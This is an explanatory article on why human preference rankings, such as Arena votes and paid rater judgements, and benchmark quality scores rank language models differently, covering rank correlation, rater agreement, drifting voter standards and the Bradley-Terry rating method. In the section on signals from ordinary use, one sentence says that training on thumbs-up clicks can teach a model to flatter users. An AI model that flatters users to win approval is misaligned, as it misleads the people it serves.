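# Why human preferences and quality scores rank language models differently

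## Quality scores, preference rankings and how to measure their disagreement

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, the question or request a user types. Developers, researchers and customers rank these models in two main ways, by scores that a fixed procedure computes and by what people prefer when they compare answers or work with a model. The two rankings are usually similar but differ over particular models. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had people solve crosswords with help from one of four models. People who worked with the smallest model, TextBabbage, got 47% of the letters right, compared with 55% to 63% for users of the other three. Yet on a five-point scale, they rated their model more helpful and more enjoyable than users of Davinci and Jumbo rated theirs.

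Ranking these long-obsolete models by letters solved would put TextBabbage last, but ranking them by enjoyment would put it second. TextBabbage's lead over Jumbo was within the margin of error for helpfulness (2.27 against 2.20) and wider for enjoyment (2.19 against 1.66).

A quality score is a number that a fixed procedure gives to a model without asking users. Most come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions across many subjects, a program extracts the model's final answers, checks them against an answer key and computes the share that match. Where no key exists, researchers often use a judge model, a second language model that grades or compares the answers. Quality scores are cheap and repeatable, so developers can recompute them after every change to a model, and researchers can score many models.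 One public leaderboard had complete benchmark results for 4,364 models, according to *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026).

A preference ranking orders models by people's choices or ratings. It is usually built from pairwise comparisons, in which a person, called the rater, judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Raters may be paid workers, experts or visitors to an arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote. The best-known arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the wins and losses into one strength number per language model.

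Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI laboratory uses Arena's leaderboard, and that by June 2026 the company's paid evaluation service had reached annualized revenue of $100 million. Its customers include laboratories and ordinary companies. The ordinary companies are no longer satisfied with standard test results and want to know which model suits their own business, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) describe a general shift in the field from single scores towards leaderboards of pairwise comparisons. In their own experiments, however, single scores gave the more reliable overall ranking, though they could underrate some strong models.

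### Correctness, quality, preference and usefulness

Disputes about which ranking to trust often confuse four things. Suppose a student asks a model to explain how vaccines work. The explanation may be correct, meaning that it agrees with established biology, which an expert can check without asking the student. The student may judge it good, which is an opinion about its quality. She may enjoy reading it, or like it better than another model's answer. And it may help her pass an exam.

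Quality is how good an answer is by a standard that other people could also apply, and correctness is the part of quality that an answer key can check. Preference is which answer or model a person would rather have, for whatever reason. One such reason is enjoyment, the pleasure of using a model. Usefulness is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it, or than with a rival model. A student can enjoy a confident, friendly explanation that is wrong and get lower marks because of it. In the crossword case, people solved the letters together with the model, so the letters solved measured usefulness. The disagreement was between how useful TextBabbage was and how useful and pleasant its users found it.

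Lee and colleagues classify such measurements by three distinctions. The first is whether the measurement covers only the finished output or the whole process that led to it, including the user's queries and edits. The second is whether the judgment is first-person, from the user who did the work, or comes from a third party, such as an outside rater or an automatic check. The third is whether it measures quality, which tends to be more objective, or preference, which includes attitudes such as enjoyment and satisfaction. Third parties can have preferences too, since a reader who didn't help write a story can agree that it is good and still dislike stories of that sort.

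Two options on each distinction make eight combinations, and the five tasks in the study supply an example of each:

| What it covers | Whose view | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Third party | Quality | Accuracy of a finished crossword |
| Output | Third party | Preference | How interesting outside raters find a metaphor |
| Output | First person | Quality | How fluent users find the model's answers |
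| Output | First person | Preference | Users' satisfaction with the metaphor they wrote |
| Process | Third party | Quality | How much users edited the model's summaries |
| Process | Third party | Preference | How many queries users chose to make during a crossword |
| Process | First person | Quality | How helpful users found the model |
| Process | First person | Preference | How much users enjoyed working with it |

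Helpfulness in this scheme means help as the user perceives it, which can differ from usefulness. An ordinary benchmark fits only the top row. An arena vote differs from that row in two ways, because the voter usually wrote the prompt and may choose for any reason. If an arena and a benchmark rank two models differently, the cause may therefore be the judges, their criteria or the prompts, and the two rankings alone are not enough to tell which.

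### Rank correlation and Kendall distance

Researchers use a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1, to measure how closely two rankings agree. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1. Two versions are common.

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, starts from the places that each model holds in the two rankings. For every model one takes the difference d between its two places, squares it, and adds up the squares. With n models and no ties,

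ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's correlation, written τ, looks at the models two at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and discordant if they do not. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

The Kendall distance, (1 − τ)/2, is the share of all pairs that the two rankings order differently. In *Correct Looks Better*, which compares accuracy rankings with rankings from pairwise choices, Remeli and Hardt (2026) prefer Kendall's τ because it converts directly into this easily understood share.

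Quality scores might rank five models A, B, C, D, E, while people's preferences rank them B, A, C, E, D.

| Model | Place by quality | Place by preference | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Five models make ten pairs, and the rankings disagree on two of them, A with B and D with E. That gives τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 and a Kendall distance of 20%. If the preference order were B, C, A, D, E, two pairs would still be discordant and the distance would still be 20%, but Spearman's ρ would fall to 0.7, because squaring the differences penalises one model moving two places more than two models moving one place each.

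Neither measure gives extra weight to the top of the list. Swapping only A and B changes either measure by the same amount as swapping only D and E, although the first swap changes the winner and the second would matter to almost no one choosing a model. There is also no accepted threshold for high agreement. Remeli and Hardt note that some earlier work uses a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8, while other researchers compare a correlation with what a simpler method achieves. They decline to label particular values "good" or "excellent". The only natural reference point is a Kendall distance of 50%, the average for a random order.

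Both measures also ignore how far apart the models are. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, uses a judge model to check answers against criteria written by legal experts. The main judge placed Kimi K2.6 above Qwen3.6-Max-Preview by 0.09 percentage points, but one of three other judge models reversed their order. A Kendall distance counts that reversal as much as one between the best and worst models. To handle exact ties, *LexRubric* uses the variant Kendall's tau-b, which enlarges the denominator to allow for pairs that tie in only one of the rankings.

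The choice of models can matter more than any of this. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) compares an automated score for open-ended writing in Khmer with the judgement of one native speaker, who rated answers from six models to 40 questions without knowing which model wrote each answer. Four were frontier models, the most capable of their time, and two were small. The two rankings of the models correlated at 0.94. With six models and no ties, swapping one adjacent pair produces that value. The score matched the speaker's preference in 97.4% of comparisons between a frontier model's answer and a small model's, but in only 59.8% of comparisons between two frontier models' answers, where chance would give 50%. One rater and six models are a small sample, but the same effect can occur in any list that mixes strong and weak models, because the many easy pairs can keep the correlation high even when the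 order at the top is close to arbitrary. The 0.94 correlation is therefore of very little use for choosing between two leading models.

### The precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers ran into the same disagreement two decades ago. Their standard quality score was BLEU, which dates from 2002. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) explains why the field trusted BLEU and how it could go wrong.

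BLEU scores a machine translation by comparing it with several human translations. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of the machine's sequences that also appear in at least one human translation. In one example sentence of 18 words and punctuation marks, 15 of the 18 single words match, as do 10 of the 17 pairs, 5 of the 16 triples and 3 of the 15 four-word sequences. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, about 0.42 here, reduced if the translation is too short. Human evaluation was slow and expensive, and BLEU had agreed well with people's ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems, so researchers came to report BLEU gains as gains in translation quality, often with no human check.

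The formula's weakness is that it constrains a translation very little. Word order counts only within matching runs of words, so one can cut the Miami sentence wherever two adjacent words don't match a human translation and shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. This allows at least 40,320 arrangements, most of them barely English. The formula also gives no credit for a synonym that none of the human translators used.

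In the 2005 evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST, human judges ranked one Arabic-to-English entry first, but it came sixth on BLEU. Across the seven entries that Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in judges' ratings of how much of the meaning each entry conveyed. Without the entry that judges ranked first, the figure was 87%. A defender of BLEU could set that entry aside as a special case, because English speakers had picked among the machine's alternative phrases and edited the result.

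The second counterexample, Systran, is harder to dismiss. It was a fully automatic, rule-based system, whereas its competitors learned from statistics of translated text. For French to English, Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a statistical system on a sixty-fourth of the available data, which gave it a BLEU score just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied. BLEU did track human judgement well among the six fully automatic entries in the NIST evaluation, but these were all statistical systems of one type, trained on the same texts, and their developers had mostly tuned them to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore advised using BLEU for monitoring changes to one system, tuning it, or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing radically different designs.

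Better metrics still have difficulty matching human rankings. *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) had one professional linguist per language pair rate five systems' translations of 200 sentences, from English to German and from Chinese to English. It then tested how well newer metrics, which are trained models, recovered the linguists' order for each sentence. The best Spearman correlations were 0.33 and 0.41, and the best metric overall chose a translation the linguist had ranked top for slightly under half of the sentences. Ranking five translations of one sentence is harder than ranking systems by their average over a whole test, and the linguists considered most of these translations good, so the metrics had only small differences to detect.

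## How human preferences are collected

Arena votes are one way to find out which model people prefer. Companies also pay raters to judge responses using written instructions, and developers watch what people do while using a product. The method can change which model looks better.

### One vote on Arena

A visitor to Arena types any prompt she likes, and the site sends it to two models. Their answers appear side by side without the models' names. She can vote straight away or keep chatting with the same two models first. To vote, she picks one answer, calls a tie or says that both are bad. The names appear only after she votes. The site draws new models after every vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026.

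Hiding the models' names keeps a developer's reputation from influencing the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from a separate mode where visitors choose the models themselves. A model could still reveal its identity by mentioning its name or maker. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, describe filtering out conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic".

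Voters are asked to compare answers instead of scoring them because it is hard to get many people to apply one grading standard. A strict voter and a lenient one may give the same answer very different marks and still agree on which of two answers is better. New prompts from visitors also help, because a developer can train a model on the questions in a fixed benchmark but cannot know exactly what the next visitor will ask.

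The design does not control who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, who may want different things from an office worker drafting emails. Some projects, such as the HUMAINE study, instead recruit raters from specific demographic groups.

No one checks that voters read both answers properly. In roughly the first 240,000 votes, conversations averaged 1.3 turns. When Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge some of the same answers and look up the facts, each comparison took three to five minutes, which is probably much longer than most visitors spend. Arena argues that its votes are high quality because unpaid visitors vote out of genuine interest. That removes one reason to click at random, but an interested voter can still skim. Chiang and colleagues also tested a statistical filter for careless voters on 25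 ordinary users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" typed a hundred times. On its stricter setting, the filter caught 13 of the 25 users with such prompts and wrongly flagged one ordinary user.

Voters also get almost no guidance on what counts as better. Arena's *How It Works* tells them to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Even a more specific word, such as "helpful", would leave room for interpretation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a way of training models on people's judgements.) Votes alone don't show whether two voters who disagree want different things or interpreted the question differently.

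### Paid raters and signals from ordinary use

A developer that pays raters can choose who judges and what standard they use. The company Cohere did this for *Command A* (2025). Each rater saw one prompt and two answers in random order, scored each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), and could mark common faults. The rater then judged one answer slightly or much better than the other, or called a tie. One evaluation covered 800 examples and used about 65 raters.

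Raters can also score separate qualities. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, about 1,000 paid US raters graded answers for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, among other things. Such scores can show that an answer is correct but hard to follow, which a single vote would not show. But scoring individual qualities first may influence a rater's overall verdict. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech models in Indian languages, raters therefore submitted their overall choice before they saw questions about six qualities, and they could not change it afterwards. Command A's raters judged individual qualities before giving their overall preference.

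Written instructions may change what raters pay attention to. Raters for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) were told to focus on substance, and only 5.9% of the reasons they wrote for their choices mentioned style, while 1.4% mentioned whether an answer agreed with the user. The researchers conclude that their guidance worked, but the written reasons are weak evidence for this, because raters told to ignore style have a motive not to mention it. Length still came up often in the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), where a keyword search linked 31.2% of the written reasons to length and 49.4% to correctness.

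Developers can also gather evidence of preferences from ordinary use by counting thumbs-up clicks, tracking whether people keep using a product, and recording how often programmers accept suggested code. These signals come from real tasks and require little or no extra effort from users. But they are ambiguous, since someone who closes the window may have finished the task or given up. Training a model on thumbs-up clicks can also teach it to flatter users.

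In 2026 Arena began ranking agents, models that carry out tasks of many steps with software tools, from signals of this sort in place of pairwise votes. It assigns a model to each session at random. Without that step, a model that people chose for their hardest jobs would look worse than it is. Three of the five signals in the first version came from users:

- whether the user clicked "approve" or "disapprove" at the end of a task
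- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it

The other two measured how quickly the agent recovered from failed commands and whether it tried to use tools that did not exist. Neither depends on the user's opinion, so the combined leaderboard was part preference ranking and part quality score.

### When ratings and choices contradict each other

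Asking people to choose between two answers is a form of comparative judgement, which psychologists have used since the 1920s on the assumption that people are more reliable when they compare two things than when they judge each alone (*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, 2025). The same study estimates that ranking translations side by side costs about a third less than the standard method, in which raters mark the errors in each translation.

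A choice does not record how much better the preferred answer is. Suppose model X words its answer slightly better on nine prompts out of ten, while model Y avoids a dangerous error on the tenth. X wins 90% of the votes. But if better wording is worth 1 point to users and avoiding the error is worth 20, Y is the more valuable model by 20 points to 9. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can reliably find the most preferred model from choices alone. To recover the missing information, they collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for answers. In practice, this information does not always change the ranking. When Cohere's researchers took account of whether raters had said "slightly" or "much" better, the models stayed in the same order.

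The best-known test of ratings against choices dates from 2023. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people score answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model now long obsolete, on a scale from 1 to 7. Separately, they had people choose between pairs of the same answers. They then checked whether the answer with the higher score was also the one people chose, over 500 comparisons:

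| | Chose neither | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two methods gave the same result in only 40.6% of comparisons, hence the paper's headline figure of about 60% disagreement. Most of the disagreements were mild, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner (45% of all comparisons). The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of comparisons, or about a third of those where both produced a winner.

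Raters also disagree when the method stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the consensus of three others and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By that rule, the scores and choices in the table agree about 63% of the time. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the headline figure may mostly reflect noise in these judgements rather than the method.

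Their experiment on models is more troubling for anyone building a ranking, because a six-point lead under one rating method disappeared under the other. They trained one program on scores and another on choices, and each program picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each prompt. Human raters then judged the picks against answers from an OpenAI model. When the raters made choices, the program trained on choices raised Alpaca's win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, while the one trained on scores raised it only to 39.2%. When the raters gave scores, the program trained on choices raised the win rate by about 4 points and the one trained on scores by about 5. With 553 prompts, a one-point gap could easily be chance, so this is not a clear reversal.

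Ghafouri and colleagues later argued that the method matters because people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They draw on decades of psychology studies in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher number, or changed their choice when "90% survival" was reworded as "10% mortality". In data on how harmful people find various prompts, excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. But these are contested questions of value, and the paper accepts that people probably have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one.

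Answers of similar quality are hard to compare, and two leading models usually produce such answers. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another, so the researchers asked only whether each reply was reasonable. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) released better data for comparing scores and choices directly. Its 31,250 human judgements include both for the same open-ended answers, with 25 scores for each answer.

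### Rising standards among Arena voters

Absolute judgements can also drift over time. Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, but the cause may be a change by its developer or a rise in users' expectations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) separate these explanations in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* by using Arena votes on models whose versions were fixed, either because the company sold a date-stamped version as unchanging or because the model's files were public. The log contains 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed, covering 2,231 pairs of models.

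The analysis compares each pair of models only with itself at different dates, so the arrival of new models cannot create a trend. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose within pairs by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). From January to August 2024, when Arena was busiest, it rose by 1.91 points a month. In a simple count of the 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

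The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the answers, while ties held steady. Voters who did pick an answer kept picking the stronger model about as often. Chen and colleagues call a model stronger if its Bradley-Terry rating over the whole period was at least 20 points higher. In 2024 such models won about two-thirds of the votes for either answer, and the trend in that share was 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). Over those seven and a half months, the 95% interval for the change in that share ran from −1.9 to 1.9 points, while the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points. During 2023, however, when there were few votes on a small set of models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points.

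People can change their minds about whether an answer is good enough without changing which of two answers they prefer. Suppose a voter thinks one answer deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 5, and she accepts anything above 4. She votes for the first. A year later she has used better models and accepts nothing below 7, so she votes "both are bad". If she had to choose, she would still choose the first, because her standard applies equally to both answers. Memory also matters, because people judge a single answer against others they have seen recently, and those keep improving, whereas in a comparison the other answer is on the screen.

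The stronger model's share of decisive votes could still change. When voters apply a higher standard, they choose "both are bad" in some comparisons where they would otherwise have picked a winner. If the stronger model would have done unusually well in those comparisons, its share of the remaining decisive votes would fall, but this did not happen in 2024.

People might instead have started asking harder questions, but adjusting for the language, subject and difficulty of prompts barely changed the trend, at 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts alone, it was 1.30. Companies might also have changed how they ran a supposedly fixed model, but the trend was still 1.16 for models whose answers stayed about the same length. Across 28 versions of the analysis, including several that adjusted for changes to Arena's web page, the trend ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points and was statistically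 significant in all but one. The log has no prompt text, though, so prompts could still have become harder in ways its labels miss, which could explain part of the rise.

Changes in who was voting explain only part of the trend. Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. (The log identifies voters by network address, which several people may share.) New voters' first votes were also more likely to be "both are bad" the later they joined, by 1.25 points per month, so they had probably formed their expectations elsewhere. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make a voter harsher in the next, which suggests a slow change in standards rather than a brief contrast effect. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether voters raised their standards or became better at spotting flaws, and their data end in August 2024.

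Across Arena, the drift hid a great deal of progress. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%. A company that tracked approval of each fixed model separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 most-judged models had got worse. Chen and colleagues removed most of this apparent decline by measuring the monthly shift on other models' pairs and subtracting it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points. Without such a correction, scores or approval rates from different years are not comparable. Pairwise choices are safer, although a ranking that counts "both are bad" as a tie is still affected by the drift, since more ties pull every win rate towards 50%.

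### How often raters agree

Even on the same day, people often disagree about the same two answers. Chiang and colleagues had experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley, judge a sample of comparisons that Arena visitors had already voted on. GPT-4-Turbo, then the top model, appeared in all of them:

| Opponent | Voter and expert 1 | Voter and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
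| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The Chatbot Arena paper attributes the disagreement between experts mainly to prompts with no single right answer, and the somewhat lower agreement between experts and voters mostly to factual errors that voters missed. It treats the agreement rates as evidence of the quality of Arena's votes. However, voters and experts favoured GPT-4-Turbo in 76% to 89% of the matches, and two people who each picked it that often at random would agree roughly 67% to 79% of the time. Agreement is likely to be lower between evenly matched models. The 62.7% agreement that Bansal and colleagues found came from comparing answers by a single model.

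Filtering the ratings raises agreement between raters. In the first round of helpfulness scores for *HelpSteer2*, kappa was 0.465, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then removed unreliable raters and kept only the three most similar scores out of up to five for each answer, which raised kappa to 0.706. Part of that gain is automatic, because discarding the scores that differ most makes the rest more consistent. The strength of raters' preferences only slightly predicts whether another rater will agree. Using data from HelpSteer2's successor, HelpSteer3, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that when all the raters but one favoured the same answer, the remaining rater agreed with them 3.65 percentage points more often if their preference was strong than if it was weak.

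Disagreement sets a ceiling on how well any score can predict a single vote. Suppose a share p of voters, more than half, would prefer answer A to answer B. Leaving ties aside, two voters picked at random agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)².

The best possible prediction is that the next voter will side with the majority, and it is right with probability p. Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

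If two voters agree on 75% of comparisons, the best possible predictor of a single vote would be right between 75% and about 85% of the time. The higher figure assumes that every comparison divides voters in the same proportion. The lower figure applies if voters are unanimous on half the comparisons and evenly split on the rest. At 65% agreement, the range is 65% to 77%. A judge model that matches three votes in four may therefore already be close to the limit.

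The same ceiling does not apply to rankings, because individual differences largely cancel out over many votes. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before listing it, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. That is enough to estimate a win rate to within about 3 percentage points. A quality score can therefore predict single votes poorly and still rank models in the same order as voters do. More votes will not remove the effect of a preference that most voters share, such as a preference for longer answers.

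## How votes are turned into a ranking

An arena with hundreds of models cannot rank them by their share of wins, because the models face different opponents. A model that wins 60% of its votes against top models is probably better than one that wins 70% against weak models. Most arenas therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and accounts for the strength of each model's opponents.

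### The Bradley-Terry model

If A wins 60 of every 100 votes against B, its odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The Bradley-Terry model is based on the assumption that odds multiply. If B's odds against C are 2, A's odds against C must be 1.5 × 2 = 3, so A should win 75% of the votes against C.

This assumption makes one number per model sufficient. Choose any model as a reference and let w be a model's odds against it. A's odds against B are then w(A)/w(B), and its chance of winning is

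P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

Arenas put these strengths on a chess-like scale by defining a rating R as 400 × log₁₀(w) plus a constant. Multiplying odds then becomes adding points, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B))/400)).

A lead of 400 points means the higher-rated model has odds of ten to one of winning a vote against the other. The constant added to every rating is arbitrary, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing without another rating to compare it with.

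The strengths themselves have to come from the votes. Suppose A won 60 votes against B and lost 40. If A's true chance of winning is p, the probability of those votes is p⁶⁰(1 − p)⁴⁰. This quantity is called the likelihood, and it is largest when p = 0.6. With more models, one multiplies together a factor like this for every pair, and a computer searches for the strengths that make the product largest. At that point each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

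wins of A = sum over A's opponents of (votes against the opponent × predicted chance of beating it).

If A had won more votes than predicted, raising its strength would make the observed votes more probable, so the search would continue. The same method can include features of the answers, which is how Arena controls for style.

### Why arenas replaced Elo

Chatbot Arena began with Elo, the rating system used in chess. After each game, Elo changes both players' ratings by K × (result − predicted result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the largest possible change. Suppose models A and B both start at 1,000, K is 32, and each wins one vote. If A wins first, it rises to 1,016 and then falls to about 998.5, while B ends at about 1,001.5. If B wins first, A ends ahead, so the ranking depends on the order of the votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024)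 recounts a demonstration on real votes in which processing them in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

Giving recent games more weight makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. A released language model usually stays the same, and an arena has the complete record of votes, so recent votes don't need extra weight. Chiang and colleagues gave these two reasons for switching to Bradley-Terry in December 2023. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds that with enough votes the Bradley-Terry fit settles on the models' true strengths, if such strengths exist, while Elo ratings never do. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, also uses Bradley-Terry because Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes.

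The switch from Elo to Bradley-Terry changed the reported uncertainty more than the ranking. Chiang and colleagues had already averaged Elo ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, which gave nearly the same ranking as Bradley-Terry but margins of error that were too wide. Because Bradley-Terry assumes that each model's strength is fixed, they also began to rate separately two versions of GPT-4 whose votes they had pooled. The March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. They could not tell whether voters really preferred the older version or whether it had faced different voters and opponents.

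### Close ratings and rank spreads

When two models' ratings differ by a small amount, people prefer the higher-rated one only very slightly more often. The last column below gives the number of direct votes between two models needed to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of the lead.

| Lead in points | Predicted share of decisive votes | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% | about 460,000 |
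| 7 | 51.0% | about 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,200 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 45 |

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models from more than 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon, and 6 points separated fifth place from tenth. By the formula, the leader would win 54% of votes against the tenth model. In Arena's separate ranking for software questions, the top model led the second by one point, or about three more wins than losses per thousand votes.

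Arena prints a 95% confidence interval beside each rating, calculated so that it would contain the true rating in 95% of repeated samples. One way to find it is the bootstrap, which draws a new set of votes at random from the old ones, allowing repeats, then refits the ratings, and does this many times to see how much they vary. LMArena's published ranking code uses a faster formula instead. The version Chiang and colleagues chose remains valid even if odds do not really multiply, but the interval then describes the best-fitting rating, which may still predict particular pairings badly.

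Arena used to let models share a rank. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so several models could tie for first. Arena now gives each model its own rank, along with a "rank spread". The best rank in the spread is calculated the same way as the old shared rank, while the worst also counts models whose intervals overlap the model's own.

These spreads can be wide. In mid-November 2026, two models on Arena's main list had the same rating, 1,485. One had 43,925 votes and a spread from 13th to 34th, while the other had 3,995 votes and a spread from 9th to 50th. Lists for a single language have fewer votes. The top model for French in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 377 votes, a margin of ±33 points, and a spread from 1st to 23rd. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), an arena for coding agents, none of the 11 entries differed significantly from its neighbours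 at the 95% level.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal. If two ratings each have an independent margin of 5 points, the margin on their difference is about 7, so a lead of 8 points would be statistically significant even though the intervals overlap. Intervals can also make models look more different than they are, because in a list of several hundred, some will miss the true rating by chance. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) accounted for these chance misses in Arena's data on 45 models. Its spreads matched Arena's for about half the models and were wider for the rest.

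### What one number per model leaves out

Voters might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle is possible if, for example, A writes better than B, B reasons better than C, and C is more concise than A. No set of ratings can reproduce it, because a model cannot be rated above another that is rated above it. Suppose an arena collects 100 votes on each pair:

| Pair | Votes | First model's share | Share after fitting |
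|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 60% | 48% |
| B against C | 70–30 | 70% | 58% |
| C against A | 55–45 | 55% | 43% |

A wins 105 votes in total, B 110 and C 85. The fit ranks B first, 12 points ahead of A, even though voters preferred A to B by 60 to 40. A is 47 points ahead of C. The predicted shares add up to the right totals. For example, B is predicted to win 52 votes against A and 58 against C, which makes 110.

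When every pair has the same number of votes, the fit uses only these totals. If the votes had been 48–52 between A and B, 58–42 between B and C, and 43–57 between C and A, there would be no cycle, but each model would have the same total as before, and so the same rating. A reader therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether the votes formed a cycle.

Cycles appear in real votes, but the evidence that they matter is weak. In early Chatbot Arena data, voters favoured Claude 2.1 over Gemini Pro in 58% of votes, Gemini Pro over GPT-3.5 Turbo in 54%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 2.1 in 51%. The 58% comes from only 74 votes and the 51% from 351, so chance could easily have produced the cycle. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used far more Arena votes to test formulas that allow cycles. These formulas predicted new votes hardly any better than Bradley-Terry.

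### Uneven sampling and ties

In the invented example, the ranking also depends on how often the arena shows each pair. If it had collected ten times as many votes on A and B, in the same proportion (600 to 400), A would come first, nearly 60 points ahead of B, although no win rate had changed. This happens because the odds in the example do not multiply, so no set of ratings can match every win rate, and the fit gives more weight to pairs with more votes. If the odds did multiply, extra votes on one pair would make the ratings more precise without systematically shifting them.

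In practice, votes per pair ranged from 30 to 3,053 among 12 models for which Chiang and colleagues published counts. They correct for this unevenness by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would choose that pair. In the example, the 1,000 votes on A and B would then count for no more than the 100 on each other pair, and B would rank first again.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the site may show new and leading models more often, and that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each pair is shown. This holds only if every pair has some chance of appearing. A retired model is never compared with models added later, so their relative ratings depend entirely on indirect comparisons through other models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that retiring models has made the rankings less reliable, partly for this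 reason.

Reweighting also cannot make up for a lack of votes. In a comparison of rating systems reported by the University of Michigan (2025), Bradley-Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and it could make a new model look too strong. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven. Arena's intervals partly address this problem by showing that a new model's rating is uncertain, but readers who look only at the rank won't see that uncertainty.

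The basic formula has only wins and losses, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, which pulls their ratings together. If A beats B by 60 votes to 40, A leads by 70 rating points. Adding 100 ties makes the count 110 to 90 and halves the lead to 35 points. The published ratings therefore understate how often the stronger model wins when voters pick a winner.

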